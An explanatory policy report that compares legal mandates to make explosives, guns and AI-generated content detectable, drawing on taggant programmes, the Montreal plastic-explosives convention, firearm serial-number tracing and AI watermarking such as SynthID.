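# Laws that require AI outputs to be detectable: lessons from explosives and firearms

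## What a detectability mandate consists of

A detectability mandate is a legal duty to make a product so that someone can later sense, recognise or trace it. Some laws require explosives to contain taggants, additives that help people find them or identify them after a blast. Others require guns to carry serial numbers, or to contain enough metal to set off a metal detector. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have extended the idea to AI outputs.

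On 10 May 1979 a bomb destroyed Nathan Allen's truck as he left work, killing him and injuring his passenger. The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) was then running a pilot programme that put microscopic, colour-coded plastic chips into explosives at the factory, and its investigators recovered some of these chips at the scene. The colours matched a batch of Tovex 220 that DuPont had made in West Virginia five months earlier. A local dealer had received part of that batch and sold two sticks to James McFillin, a relative and neighbour of Allen. A jury convicted McFillin in December 1980. These facts come from the Fourth Circuit's ruling upholding the verdict, *United States of America v. James L. McFillin* (1981).

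In January 2026, after US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, a picture spread online that appeared to show people in military fatigues leading him from a plane. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put copies through Google's image search, which labelled some of them "made with Google AI" but not others. The label came from SynthID, Google's watermark, an imperceptible pattern in the content that a matching detector can find. The watermark linked the picture to Google's tools but did not identify who made it. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, could name a likely author only because an X user had posted that he made the picture.

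### The parts of a mandate

Every mandate requires a product or output to contain something detectable. This can be a mark, meaning anything added so that a reader can recognise or trace the product or output, such as a taggant or a serial number. It can also be a property the product already has, such as the metal in a gun, in which case the law sets a minimum.

A detectability mandate also makes someone responsible for adding the mark or detection agent. Lawmakers usually choose makers and importers, who are known and far fewer than users. ATF's *Identification of firearms and armor piercing ammunition*, for instance, requires licensed manufacturers and importers to engrave, cast or stamp an individual serial number on each gun's frame or receiver. The American law on plastic explosives also covers people who handle them later. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plastic Explosives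 Convention*, a 1996 act made it unlawful to manufacture, import, ship, receive or possess plastic explosive that lacks a detection agent.

A mark is useless without a reader, which may be a person's eye, a microscope, a sensor or a piece of software. The reader can take longer to develop than the mark. When the Office of Technology Assessment, then an advisory body of the US Congress, examined taggants in 1980, the leading detection taggant was a microcapsule that gave off a distinctive vapour. The instrument needed to detect this vapour, at parts per trillion, was still in development.

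Whoever reads a mark also needs a record to trace it to its source. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, the broadcaster KION reported, ATF traced the rifle to a 2013 purchase in less than half an hour because it held the files of a gun dealer that had since closed. The National Academies' *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) notes that what a taggant in an explosive reveals likewise depends on the information in the code, how often the codes change and how much record keeping goes with them. Mandates that aim only at sensing don't need such records, since a metal detector works without a registry.

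The last part is a penalty for tampering. This is simple to apply to plastic explosive. Lawful plastic explosive must contain a detection agent, so possessing unmarked material is itself an offence, and prosecutors need not show who omitted or removed the agent. Most photographs, however, are made without AI, so a missing watermark is no evidence of tampering, and a law against possessing unmarked pictures would make nearly everyone an offender. A penalty for AI marks therefore has to apply to the act of removing them, and prosecutors must prove that someone did so.

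### Who makes an AI output

A generative model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large set of examples and uses them to produce new text, images, audio or video. Text models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, compares the random choice to a roll of "virtual dice". Many image models start with a random picture that looks like television static and edit it step by step until it fits the request. Both methods leave some freedom in the output, which is needed to hide a watermark. A request for a children's story leaves plenty of freedom, while a request for the exact text of the Declaration of Independence leaves none.

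The provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. When the model runs on the provider's own computers, the provider can mark each output or keep a copy before the user sees it. But the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers fixed by training, are public, so anyone can download the model, run it and alter it. The developer then can't see or control what the model produces, as Srinivasan points out. The nearest physical comparison would be a gunmaker that gave away its factory, including the stamping machine, and let each new owner decide whether to use that machine.

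### Sensing, recognising and tracing

Detectability mandates serve three purposes: sensing that an item is present, for example inside a closed suitcase; recognising what kind of item it is; and tracing it to a source. The Office of Technology Assessment built its 1980 report around a similar division. Detection taggants would let a machine at an airport find a concealed explosive, while identification taggants would survive the explosion and lead investigators to the last legal purchasers of the batch.

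Sensing is barely a separate task for AI outputs, because nobody has to discover that a picture on a screen is there. People want to know whether AI made it, and whose AI. The simplest watermark answers only the first question, because its detector returns just yes or no. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) call this a zero-bit watermark in *SoK*, a survey of watermarking research. A multi-bit watermark also carries a message, such as the model version or a code for the user, so it can be used for tracing too.

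Several other techniques compete with watermarks or supplement them. Provenance metadata is a digitally signed record, attached to a file, of how it was made or changed. The open industry standard is C2PA, whose records are called Content Credentials. A provider can also keep logs of its outputs, or store content fingerprints, which are compact descriptions computed from each output so that copies can be matched to it later. A model fingerprint is a natural or planted trait that shows which model produced an output or which model another one derives from. Forensic detection judges from the content alone. Euronews (2026) reported that the German company Detesia tried this on the Maduro picture and found "substantial evidence" of AI generation.

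| Mandate or technique | Job | What a successful reading gives |
|---|---|---|
| Detection taggant in explosives | Sensing | An explosive is present |
| Identification taggant in explosives | Recognising, tracing | Product and batch; with sales records, a list of buyers |
| Serial number on a gun | Tracing | With sales records, the last known retail purchaser |
| Minimum metal in a gun | Sensing | A metal object is present |
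| Watermark | Recognising; tracing if it carries a message | AI made or altered the content, and often whose tool did |
| Provenance metadata | Recognising, tracing | A signed history of the file |
| Log or content fingerprint | Recognising, tracing | A match with a stored output |
| Model fingerprint | Tracing | The model behind an output, or behind another model |
| Forensic detection | Recognising | An estimate that AI made the content |

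### How a mandate differs from a ban, a licence and a refusal

A ban forbids the product, while a licensing rule limits who may make or sell it. One law can contain both a licensing rule and a marking duty. The U.S. Code's *Unlawful acts* section, for example, forbids unmarked plastic explosive and also forbids importing, manufacturing or dealing in explosives without a licence. Refusal is particular to AI. The provider trains or configures the system to decline certain requests, so it never produces the harmful output.

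A detectability mandate does not make a product harmless. A tagged explosive still explodes, and a watermarked picture still fools anyone who does not check it. The mandate acts after production, by deterring misuse and helping investigators. Sensing can also prevent harm if, for example, an airport scanner detects a bomb in time. The U.S. Code gives the purpose of the international convention on marking plastic explosives as "deterring and detecting" unlawful acts. In a separate study of gunpowder, the National Academies set a stricter test, requiring that taggants "lead to faster apprehension and more certain conviction".

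A detectability mandate can help investigators without deterring offenders. McFillin argued on appeal that the public knew little about taggants. If he had not heard of them either, the chips could help convict him but could not have deterred him. Deterrence requires publicity, from which a careful offender also learns that there is something to remove.

### Removal, forgery and error

A mark can fail in two directions, and in each direction the failure can be an accident or somebody's intention.

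A missed detection occurs when a detector reports a marked item as unmarked. Removal means deliberately making a marked item read as unmarked. It can be hard to tell removal from an accident, as with the unlabelled copies of the Maduro picture. Full Fact thought that cropping, a filter, a screenshot or a photograph of the original might explain them, and Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, said that significant editing can damage or remove a SynthID watermark. People often do such things to pictures for innocent reasons.

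A false positive is the opposite error: the detector reports an unmarked item as marked. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked items for which this happens. Zhao and colleagues define it strictly for watermarks. A detector has a false positive rate of at most ε if, for any fixed piece of content x,

Pr[Detect(x) = true] ≤ ε,

where the probability runs over the random choice of the secret key that the detector uses. The important words are "any fixed piece of content". The limit applies to every photograph and every style of prose, so the detector cannot be accurate on average and unfair to one group of writers. Forensic detection offers no such guarantee. Its error rates come from tests on limited collections of examples, and Zhao and colleagues report that they typically do not fall below one in a thousand. A platform that checked a million human-made images at that rate would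 wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. At 1%, a rate that Srinivasan considers too high for many practical uses, it would flag 10,000.

A detector that performs well in tests may perform differently once deployed. Full Fact (2026) found in October that Google's SynthID detector reported five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the tool.

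Forgery means giving an item a mark that falsely identifies its source. Unlike a false positive, forgery is deliberate, so a low false positive rate does not protect against it. Srinivasan guessed in 2024 that removing marks would be a more common problem than forging them, which seems right as long as people mainly want to pass AI content off as real. Forgery matters more once people use marks to blame a particular provider or user.

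Protecting a watermark against removal makes forgery easier. A watermark designed to survive editing also survives a malicious edit, which can turn a harmless output into a damaging one that still carries the provider's mark. Zhao and colleagues propose two separate checks on the same content. A tolerant check would recognise AI outputs, and a strict one, for assigning blame, would accept only exact matches with what the model produced. They also point out that no watermark can withstand every possible change. If someone replaces the content with something unrelated, a detector with a low false positive rate should find nothing.

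### Questions for comparing mechanisms

Taggants, serial numbers and watermarks have little in common physically, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

Most detectability mandates include deliberate exemptions. The U.S. ban on undetectable guns, passed in 1988, exempts guns made before the act and guns certified for military or intelligence use. In an AI mandate, the obvious candidates for exemption are foreign providers and open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

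A detectability mandate has to address which marks survive ordinary handling. For an explosive, that includes detonation. For a picture, it means compression, cropping and screenshots, and for text, it means light editing.

The law tends to require that marks be hard to remove rather than impossible to remove. ATF's rule requires a serial number "not susceptible of being readily obliterated, altered, or removed", and the word "readily" leaves room for numbers that a determined person could still remove. Srinivasan takes a similar view of watermarks. He thinks the realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that most content from popular models stays identifiable, and he expects watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high.

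Srinivasan warned in 2024 that a developer can build detectors only for its own watermark, which would leave the public to try one tool after another. Providers have since reduced this problem. *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reports that Google released its detector worldwide on 7 October 2026 and said it would soon work on Apple's models. SynthID watermarks can also identify other companies' output. Full Fact's *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) describes one that showed OpenAI's tools had generated a picture of the British home secretary. OpenAI also has a detector, which identified a fake photograph of a bombed tower in Riyadh, according to Full Fact's *AI picture of Saudi tower attack circulates online* (2026). However, Zhao and colleagues note that access to a detector can sometimes help people remove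 the watermark.

Finally, a reading usually proves less than people assume. The Office of Technology Assessment admitted that its questionnaire to police chiefs wrongly implied that a taggant could identify the last legal purchaser, when it could only yield a list of them. Google has said that its watermark cannot show whether AI created a whole image or altered an existing one. In McFillin's case, the chips identified the batch, and sales records identified a buyer. The prosecution also had wires from the trunk of his car that matched those at the scene, and a notebook in his handwriting that listed the shifts Allen had worked.

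## Taggants in explosives

The chips that helped convict James McFillin were identification taggants, which investigators read after an explosion. Detection taggants help people find explosives before they go off. In 1980 the US Senate considered a bill that would have required both. Since then, most countries have joined a treaty that requires detection taggants in plastic explosives, but Switzerland is the only country known to have required identification taggants.

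### From a coded chip to a list of buyers

The American pilot programme used a chip from 3M that looked like a flake of paint. It had layers of different colours, whose order was the code. One outer layer responded to a magnet and another glowed under ultraviolet light, which helped investigators find the chip in rubble. The National Research Council chapter *Taggants for Preblast and Postblast Identification of Explosives* (1998) gives the recommended dose as one pound of chips per ton of explosive. A detonation front reaches about 3,000°C, but only for an instant, so well-designed chips can survive it.

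After a bombing, investigators collect debris, a laboratory separates out the chips and an analyst reads their colour code under a microscope. The manufacturer's records show which explosives carried that code and when. Investigators then follow sales records through distributors and shops to a list of the last legal purchasers, which they pursue through ordinary detective work.

This chain fails at its first step if searchers find too few chips. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Taggants in Explosives* (1980) judged that a trained team could probably recover usable debris under most conditions, though fire or confinement might damage the chips. ATF's progress report, *Study of Marking, Rendering Inert, and Licensing of Explosive Materials*, describes less successful tests in Israel in May 1998 on two vehicle bombs, each holding a ton of tagged explosive. High winds delayed the search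 until the next day, when searchers found nine identifiable chips at one site and none of the glass beads used as the taggant at the other.

In Switzerland, forensic scientists must find ten chips with the same code before they conclude that a bomb contained tagged explosive. The threshold guards against stray chips. The National Research Council pointed out that if a quarry blasted gypsum with tagged explosive and the chips survived processing into wallboard, they could turn up in the rubble of any building that contained the board.

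Tracing can also fail at the point of sale. In the National Academies' *Identification*, a chapter on black and smokeless powder, a second committee rated investigators' ability to name the last legal purchaser of a known powder. It was low with taggants alone, moderate with sales records alone and high with both. Even with both, the committee rated the chance of reaching a suspect as only moderate, because the buyer may not be the bomber. If the explosives were stolen, for example, the sales records lead to the victim of the theft. According to ATF, about 52 percent of American explosives thefts between 1978 and 1995 were from users who had bought within their own state and needed no federal licence.

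A taggant has some value even without sales records, because investigators can compare chips from a bombing with those in powder from a suspect's home, or link two bombings. With records, it can also narrow a search early. In a case imagined by the National Academies, eight local shops have sold thousands of pounds of the powder used in a bomb. A shop assistant recognises a man with a possible motive but can't recall which powder he bought, so a judge would probably refuse a search warrant. If a taggant narrowed the source to 100 pounds sold by two shops, and their registers listed three buyers including that man, the judge might grant one.

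### The American pilot and the 1980 assessment

The pilot ran from 1977 to 1980. The Aerospace Corporation managed it for ATF, and four manufacturers (Atlas, DuPont, Hercules and Independent) put 3M chips into 6.4 million pounds of packaged explosives, according to an interim report by the National Academies. All of it was cap-sensitive, meaning a blasting cap alone can set it off. The project tested whether factories could add the chips, keep the records and help investigators recover the codes. Westinghouse, which made a rival ceramic particle, withdrew early after a dispute over liability. The particle's gritty texture made some explosives more sensitive to impact unless it had a plastic coating.

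The Senate bill would have gone much further, requiring both kinds of taggant in all explosive materials and records of where each coded batch went. Makers of explosives and gunpowder objected that the technology was unfinished, possibly unsafe, expensive and of little use to the police. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs asked the Office of Technology Assessment to examine these claims.

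The Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with the police on the usefulness of taggants. It concluded that taggants would help against most bombers but doubted their value against the most sophisticated terrorists and professional criminals. It estimated that terrorists carried out about 12 percent of bombings and other criminals 11 percent, while mentally disturbed people and vandals or experimenters accounted for nearly all the rest. These shares are uncertain because investigators had established a motive in only 23 percent of the bombings reported to ATF in 1977 and 38 percent in 1978. The office tried to calculate how many bombings taggants would solve or deter and found it impossible.

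The experts split by profession over whether bombers would evade the system. Almost all the explosives specialists thought bombers could get around taggants and assumed they would. Police and terrorism experts almost all thought most bombers would not bother, or would do it badly. The office agreed with the police and terrorism experts. As an analogy, it noted that hijackings with smuggled weapons had stopped even though people could in principle get weapons past airport screening. The analogy suits detection taggants better than identification taggants, because a traveller can see the screening machine and expects to be caught on the spot.

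Tests showed no sign that the 3M chip was incompatible with dynamites, gels, slurries, emulsions or black powder. The chip did react with one brand of smokeless powder and one booster material, at high temperatures and at concentrations far higher than anyone proposed to use. The office treated both as incompatible until someone showed otherwise. This mattered because criminals often filled pipe bombs with gunpowder, and the office thought that a programme that left out gunpowder would be of limited use.

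The cost depended on how often the code changed and which explosives the law covered. The office estimated that a modest programme, with both kinds of taggant and one code per product per year, would cost $30 million annually. A middle version, with a new code for every shift, would have cost $45 million and raised the price of cap-sensitive explosives by about 12 percent. With identification taggants alone, that version would have cost roughly $25 million. The most ambitious version, at $268 million, would have changed codes with each 10,000-pound batch, used many more airport sensors and included blasting agents, the cheap mixtures of ammonium nitrate and fuel oil that mines use in enormous quantities.

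The office gave Congress three choices: pass a law and set a procedure for starting the programme, postpone the law while development continued, or drop taggants and look for other ways to help the police. Congress adopted no programme and cut off ATF's funding for taggant research. Judging by the assessment, the most likely reasons are that neither taggant was ready, the smokeless powder problem was unresolved and the industry that would have to comply was opposed. Ending the research left the safety question unsettled, and eighteen years later the National Academies still had no definitive answer on whether the chips were compatible with gunpowder.

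### Switzerland's mandate

Switzerland passed an explosives law in 1977, after a run of bombings in the 1960s and 1970s and criticism from abroad that it let people buy and store explosives too freely. Detailed rules followed in 1980. Taggants were a small part of the package. According to the National Research Council's *Summary of European Site Visit* (1998), buyers also had to take a course and pass an examination, users had to lock explosives away, and sellers had to keep sales records for five years. The storage rules were meant to reduce the number of retailers, which fell from 200 or 300 to fewer than 50.

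The tagging requirement covers explosives made for blasting, including imports. When American reviewers visited in the 1990s, it did not cover military explosives, exports, gunpowder for shooting, fireworks, fertiliser or explosives mixed on site.

Switzerland at first required each type of explosive to have its own code. Manufacturers made so many mistakes, sometimes putting two codes into one product, that the authorities dropped the requirement after two years. Since then, each manufacturer has used a single code for all its products, changing it every six months or after a set tonnage. This made the system workable but less precise. ATF found that one code can appear in more than 50 products sold to as many as 300 distributors and users. The Swiss can always trace a chip to the manufacturer and the period, but often not to the last buyers.

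The best-known evidence for taggants comes from Swiss records of 254 bomb attacks between 1984 and 1994.

| Swiss bomb attacks, 1984–1994 | Cases | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators found taggants | 63 | 28 | 44.4% |
| Investigators found no taggants | 191 | 31 | 16.2% |
| All | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |

The National Research Council printed the total solved as 54, but its own rows add up to 59, the figure that ATF gives.

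The gap between 44 and 16 percent is too wide to be due to chance, but the taggants may not have caused it, and Swiss officials told ATF that they claimed no cause and effect. The two groups contain different crimes. Tagged explosives come from a licensed trade with locked stores and sales registers, so a theft or purchase leaves evidence other than the taggants. The untagged group includes fireworks, sporting powder, military explosives and foreign material. Some cases may also be in the wrong group, because Swiss investigators did not search for taggants in every case and assumed that an explosive was untagged if they found none. A thorough investigation was therefore more likely to put a case in the tagged group, and probably more likely to solve it.

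Swiss officials gave a more modest figure in 1996, estimating that taggants had served as evidence in about 15 prosecutions since the law took effect. They valued the taggants for identifying stolen explosives and linking attacks by the same person. High-profile bombings stopped after 1980, but political violence was also declining across that part of Europe.

American reviewers had further doubts about copying the scheme. Switzerland produced 6 to 11 million pounds of tagged explosives a year, while American production was about 5 billion pounds. Swiss factories worked in batches, and ATF thought that the continuous production common in the United States would mix old and new codes too much. The Swiss also sought only to identify the manufacturer, whereas ATF wanted to identify the last legal purchaser. American law already helped with that by requiring packages of high explosives to show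 the maker, date and shift of production. Those markings supported 240 traces in 1995, according to the National Research Council. They help most when police recover stolen or unexploded material, though packaging sometimes survives a blast.

The Swiss mandate is still law. The 1 January 2024 version of the Swiss Federal Council's explosives ordinance, *SprstV* (2000), requires explosives to contain an evenly distributed substance that reliably reveals their origin and period of manufacture even after an explosion. A central office for explosives must approve the substance and its concentration. Fedpol's *Sprengmittelliste Teil 1* (2026) shows that this office was still updating its register of explosives in June 2026.

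The rest of Europe has shown occasional interest. Swissinfo's *Swiss explosives tracing attracts EU interest* reported that after British police foiled a plot against transatlantic airliners in 2006, the EU's justice commissioner, Franco Frattini, wanted taggants at the top of the agenda for a conference on terrorism. It also noted that Switzerland was still the only country with such a law. A Swiss explosives expert, Gunter Schwarz, cautioned that terrorists would look for explosives outside the monitored trade.

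### Objections and replies

Schwarz's point is the strongest objection to identification taggants in the United States. Between 1992 and 1996, ATF counted 14,282 bombings and attempted bombings, including firebombs. Commercial high explosives were the filler in 126 of them, or 0.9 percent, and blasting agents in 29. Firearm tracing has a similar gap for homemade guns, as do AI marking laws for systems they don't cover.

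Supporters reply that commercial explosives are used in a larger share of the bombings that kill or injure people than of all incidents. They also argue that bombers who make their own main charge may still depend on commercial components. The National Research Council thought that tagging those components could be about as useful to investigators as tagging all ammonium nitrate, but added that nobody had established under what conditions such tags would survive a large bomb. British officials regarded the Irish Republican Army's resort to homemade explosives as a sign that controls on commercial explosives had worked, although the group could still build very powerful bombs.

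Both investigators and mining companies worried about contamination. Investigators risked finding a mixture of codes, caused by contamination in the factory or by residue from old blasting. To limit contamination in the factory, Swiss inspectors tested samples of each product and accepted no more than one old taggant for every ten new ones. Officials remembered only one sample out of roughly 10,000 that contained no taggants. Mining companies risked getting plastic and iron in their products, and makers of ceramics, glass and computer chips feared that even traces would spoil their materials. Switzerland has virtually no mining industry, so its experience could not be used to test these fears. Restricting the mandate to packaged, cap-sensitive explosives, which made up less than 5 percent of American production, would have reduced both problems.

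The same restriction would have made the cost easier to bear. At 1990s prices, chips of the size tested in America cost about 16 cents per pound of explosive, and the larger Swiss chips cost 9 cents. That would have added 6 to 11 percent to the price of a premium dynamite at $1.50 a pound, but 60 to 109 percent to the price of a blasting agent at 15 cents a pound, not counting spending on machinery or records. The manufacturer said that some of its prices would fall if the United States tagged all its cap-sensitive explosives, with one grade dropping from $200 to $133 a pound.

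Those who thought taggants were unsafe could point to an explosion at an Arkansas plant in July 1979. The owner, Goex, claimed that taggants in boosters it was reworking had caused the blast. The other side denied it, the parties settled out of court, and nobody established the cause. Supporters could point to Switzerland, where factories and importers had handled 50,000 metric tons of tagged explosives by 1996 without an accident attributed to the taggants. This is strong evidence of safety for the products the Swiss use, but weak evidence for smokeless powder or the TNT-based boosters that caused concern in 1980, because Switzerland tagged neither.

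Manufacturers also feared lawsuits, because a taggant that helps police trace explosives to a manufacturer or seller also helps injured people and their lawyers do so. The National Research Council agreed that this might increase the number of suits but thought that many would fail. An identification taggant does not stop a bomb from exploding, so a victim would struggle to show that a faulty one caused the injury, and the bomber's crime would matter more than any defect. The council was less confident about the use of taggants in criminal trials, because most of the newer techniques had undergone too little testing and peer review to be sure of meeting American standards for scientific evidence.

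### The verdicts of 1998

Congress took up taggants again in 1996, a year after a bomb destroyed the federal building in Oklahoma City. Two National Research Council committees reported in 1998, one on explosives and one on black and smokeless powder.

The powder committee listed seven characteristics of an ideal taggant. It would pose no real or perceived risk to health or safety. It would work in every powder and survive the blast, and police with modest training and equipment could use it. It would not alter the powder's performance or harm the environment, and it would cost little at every stage from factory to shop. Bombers would find it extremely difficult to remove. It would carry unique information that was easy to read.

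The committee admitted that no taggant could have all of these properties, and some of them conflict. A particle tough enough to survive an explosion is unlikely to decompose harmlessly in soil. A DNA taggant could identify a single canister of powder, but the equipment to read it cost up to $70,000. One American company already used a simpler method, colouring some granules red, green or blue so that customers could tell its powders apart. The coloured granules reveal only the maker and product line, but forensic experts told the National Academies that they sometimes helped considerably by ruling out hundreds of other powders.

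The explosives committee found that tagging was technically feasible but recommended against requiring it, because the likely benefits did not justify the cost at the existing level of bombing. It called for research so that a suitable taggant would be ready if the threat grew. If that happened, the committee wanted the government to start by tagging packaged, cap-sensitive explosives, provided they were contributing to the increase. It also warned that adopting one design too early could discourage the development of better ones.

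The powder committee reached a similar conclusion. It held that a mandate would be justified only if powder bombings were frequent and severe enough, thorough tests showed the taggants to be safe and effective, and the benefits to society exceeded the costs. Powder bombings caused fewer than 10 deaths and 100 injuries a year, and no taggant had been fully tested, so the committee considered a mandate unjustified. In the meantime, it recommended building a complete national database of the powders on sale, a cheaper measure that would help laboratories identify more powders without taggants.

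Both verdicts depended on the threat at the time and on thin evidence about benefits. Neither ATF nor the FBI kept statistics on how many bombings police solved, so no one could say how many more they would solve with taggants.

### The Montreal convention

The requirement to make plastic explosives detectable began with the destruction of Pan American flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (2010), the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, then took up the issue. States concluded the treaty in Montreal on 1 March 1991, and it entered into force on 21 June 1998. It had 143 parties by April 2010 and, according to the encyclopaedia article *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives*, 155 by October 2018.

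Plastic explosives are difficult to detect by smell because they give off very little vapour. ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991) covers mixtures that are malleable at room temperature, include a binder and contain a high explosive whose vapour pressure is below 10⁻⁴ pascals at 25°C, about a billionth of atmospheric pressure. Mixing in a small amount of a substance that evaporates more readily makes them easier to detect.

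The treaty obliges each state to prevent the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives and their movement across its borders. A technical annex lists the permitted detection agents and the minimum share of each by mass:

| Detection agent | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Ethylene glycol dinitrate (EGDN) | 0.2% |
| 2,3-Dimethyl-2,3-dinitrobutane (DMNB) | 1.0% |
| para-Mononitrotoluene (p-MNT) | 0.5% |

An explosive that already contains enough of one of these detection agents in its normal recipe counts as marked. The United States chose DMNB for its military and sheet explosives, as did Switzerland, according to the National Research Council. In a Swiss experiment with markers in a different class of explosive, the detectors picked out explosives workers and people taking heart medicine, but no criminals. A marker is much more useful if few innocent people carry traces of it.

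States can update the annex without renegotiating the treaty. A commission of 15 to 19 experts reviews the technology and recommends changes, which take effect unless five or more states object within 90 days. States have used this procedure twice, to remove a fourth agent in 2002 and to raise the minimum for DMNB from 0.1 to 1.0 percent in 2005.

The treaty gave civilian holders three years from its entry into force in their country to use up, destroy, mark or disable old unmarked stocks. Military and police authorities had fifteen years, which for the first parties ended in June 2013. The treaty exempts small quantities for research, training and forensic work. It also exempts explosives already built into authorised military devices, and those that manufacturers built in during the first three years.

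British defence officials told the American reviewers in 1997 that they saw little value in extending markers beyond the plastic explosives the treaty covers. They expected better detectors to make markers less relevant and thought that determined people could remove them. They also noted that security staff might need separate detectors for marked and unmarked explosives.

### Why detection spread and identification did not

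According to the interim report of the National Academies, the Institute of Makers of Explosives and the National Mining Association both endorsed detection taggants in plastic explosives and opposed identification taggants in general. Mining used about 90 percent of the more than 4 billion pounds of commercial explosives produced each year. An identification mandate would have applied to all of that business, whereas a mandate for plastic explosives barely affected it. Los Angeles bomb squad officers, who had more to gain from tracing, also told the committee that they strongly preferred finding bombs before they exploded.

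Detection taggants also had fewer alternatives than identification taggants. Police investigating a bombing without taggants can still use chemical residue, fragments of the device, packaging codes and witnesses, but an unmarked plastic explosive gives off very little that an airport vapour detector can pick up.

Governments had a reason to act together because a bomb made in one country can be loaded onto a plane in a second and explode over a third. Each country's passengers are safer if all other producing countries mark their explosives. Identification taggants are useful mainly where investigators can follow domestic sales records, so a country gains less when its neighbours use them too. A treaty on them would also have needed compatible codes and registers, whereas the Montreal convention needed only a short list of chemicals and minimum concentrations.

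Armed forces were another obstacle. The Swiss military strongly opposed tagging its explosives, and the Swiss Federal Council still exempts explosives intended for the police and army from the identification requirement, but not from the detection requirement.

Tracing explosives was of little use in some countries with serious bombing problems. British investigators usually knew that the Irish Republican Army was responsible for a bombing. Its large bombs used fertiliser that it could get from sympathetic farmers, so taggants in commercial explosives would have given investigators almost no new information.

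## Serial numbers and other marks that trace guns

An identification taggant has to survive an explosion and be found in the rubble, but a gun is usually intact after a crime, so anyone who recovers it can read its serial number. The United States has required serial numbers on all commercially made guns since 1968, and police now request hundreds of thousands of traces a year.

### The duty to number guns

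The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires licensed manufacturers and importers to put a serial number on each gun. The number goes on the frame or receiver, the main structural part, which houses the firing mechanism. Every gun has one, and it is the only part that legally counts as a firearm (Cohen and Long, *Firearms*, 2025). If the receiver has two halves, as in the AR-15 rifle, ATF treats the lower half as the gun. An owner can therefore replace the barrel, stock or slide without losing the number.

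ATF's regulations set a minimum depth and size for the characters in a serial number. They also require guns to be marked with the model, the calibre, and the name and location of the business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Only people licensed to be in the firearms business must mark guns, so someone who makes one for personal use need not. This exemption mattered little until guns became easy to make at home.

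### From a recovered gun to its first buyer

On 4 July 2022 a gunman fired on a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, killing seven people and injuring nearly 50. He left his gun behind, and ATF's Chicago office began an urgent trace.

To trace a gun, investigators send its markings to ATF's National Tracing Center, which handles requests only from agencies conducting genuine criminal investigations. The markings identify the manufacturer or importer, whose records show where the gun went next. The centre follows it through the wholesaler to the shop, and the shop's records name the customer. In the Highland Park shooting, the customer was Robert Crimo III, whom police had not yet identified. They arrested him within hours (ATF, 2026), and he is now serving a life sentence.

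Each gun business keeps its own records, and ATF's tracing centre has to ask for them because there is no national register of gun owners. Some large manufacturers and wholesalers let the centre search their records online by serial number, according to ATF's *Fact Sheet* on the centre. Dealers who close must send their records to ATF within 30 days, and ATF stores them for future traces.

A trace therefore depends on paperwork that private businesses may have filled out decades earlier, and the paperwork is often faulty. ATF's *Fact Sheet* for fiscal year 2025 reports 8,472 compliance inspections, of which 4,604 found no violations. The most common violation, with 40,763 instances, was failure to keep an accurate, complete and timely record of guns acquired and sold. ATF carried out about one inspection for every 15 licence holders that year, so many errors probably go unnoticed until a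 trace fails.

How long businesses must keep records is also in dispute. Dealers once had to keep them for 20 years, but since 2022 the requirement has been indefinite. In 2026 ATF proposed a fixed period again and asked the public whether it should be 20 or 30 years, according to Mondaq's *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*. A well-kept gun can outlast either period, and after that its serial number may no longer help investigators trace it. Anyone who requires AI providers to log their outputs will also have to decide how long providers must keep the logs.

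### What a trace does not show

A trace ends at the first retail sale, so it does not show whether the buyer later sold the gun privately, gave it away or had it stolen. Federal law does not require private sellers to keep records. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in 2024, the trace led to the rifle's original buyer in Bethel Park, Pennsylvania, who was not the gunman. ATF agents were on their way to interview him when further intelligence allowed them to identify the gunman as Thomas Crooks.

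The Citizens Committee for the Right to Keep and Bear Arms' *Amicus Brief* (2024), which gun-rights groups filed with the Supreme Court, bases its case against tracing on this limit. It argues that criminals don't buy their guns at retail from licensed dealers, so the first buyer's name usually will not solve the crime. This is a fair objection to assuming that a trace identifies the offender. But the first buyer can be a useful witness and is sometimes the offender, as at Highland Park.

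Traces can also help investigators whether or not the buyer is guilty. After a shooter killed six people at a Nashville school in 2023, traces led agents to the shops that had sold the guns. Surveillance footage and interviews there helped confirm that the shooter had acted alone. In Atlanta, a dealer reported suspicious bulk purchases, and traces of about 116 guns revealed other dealers and straw purchasers, people who buy guns on someone else's behalf. This led investigators to a group smuggling guns to Mexican cartels.

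ATF processed more than 645,000 trace requests in fiscal year 2023 and says it processed nearly 640,000 in 2024. It received 654,879 in 2025. In a response to public comments, ATF said that requests had grown by nearly 70 percent over ten fiscal years.

ATF says that roughly 75 percent of requests produce a lead that police can use. With more than 600,000 requests a year, that would be at least 450,000 leads. In the same leaflet, written to defend the tracing centre, ATF says that traces are critical in solving "thousands of crimes per year". If both figures are right, only a small share of leads decide a case. Many requests concern guns that police seized from someone already in custody, so a trace may reveal something about trafficking but isn't needed to find a suspect.

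### When someone removes the number

It is a federal crime to possess a gun knowing that someone has removed, obliterated or altered its serial number, if the gun has ever moved in interstate or foreign commerce. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutors need not show who tampered with the number or that anyone used the gun in another crime. Without this separate offence, removing the number could protect everyone who later handled the gun, because police rarely witness the removal.

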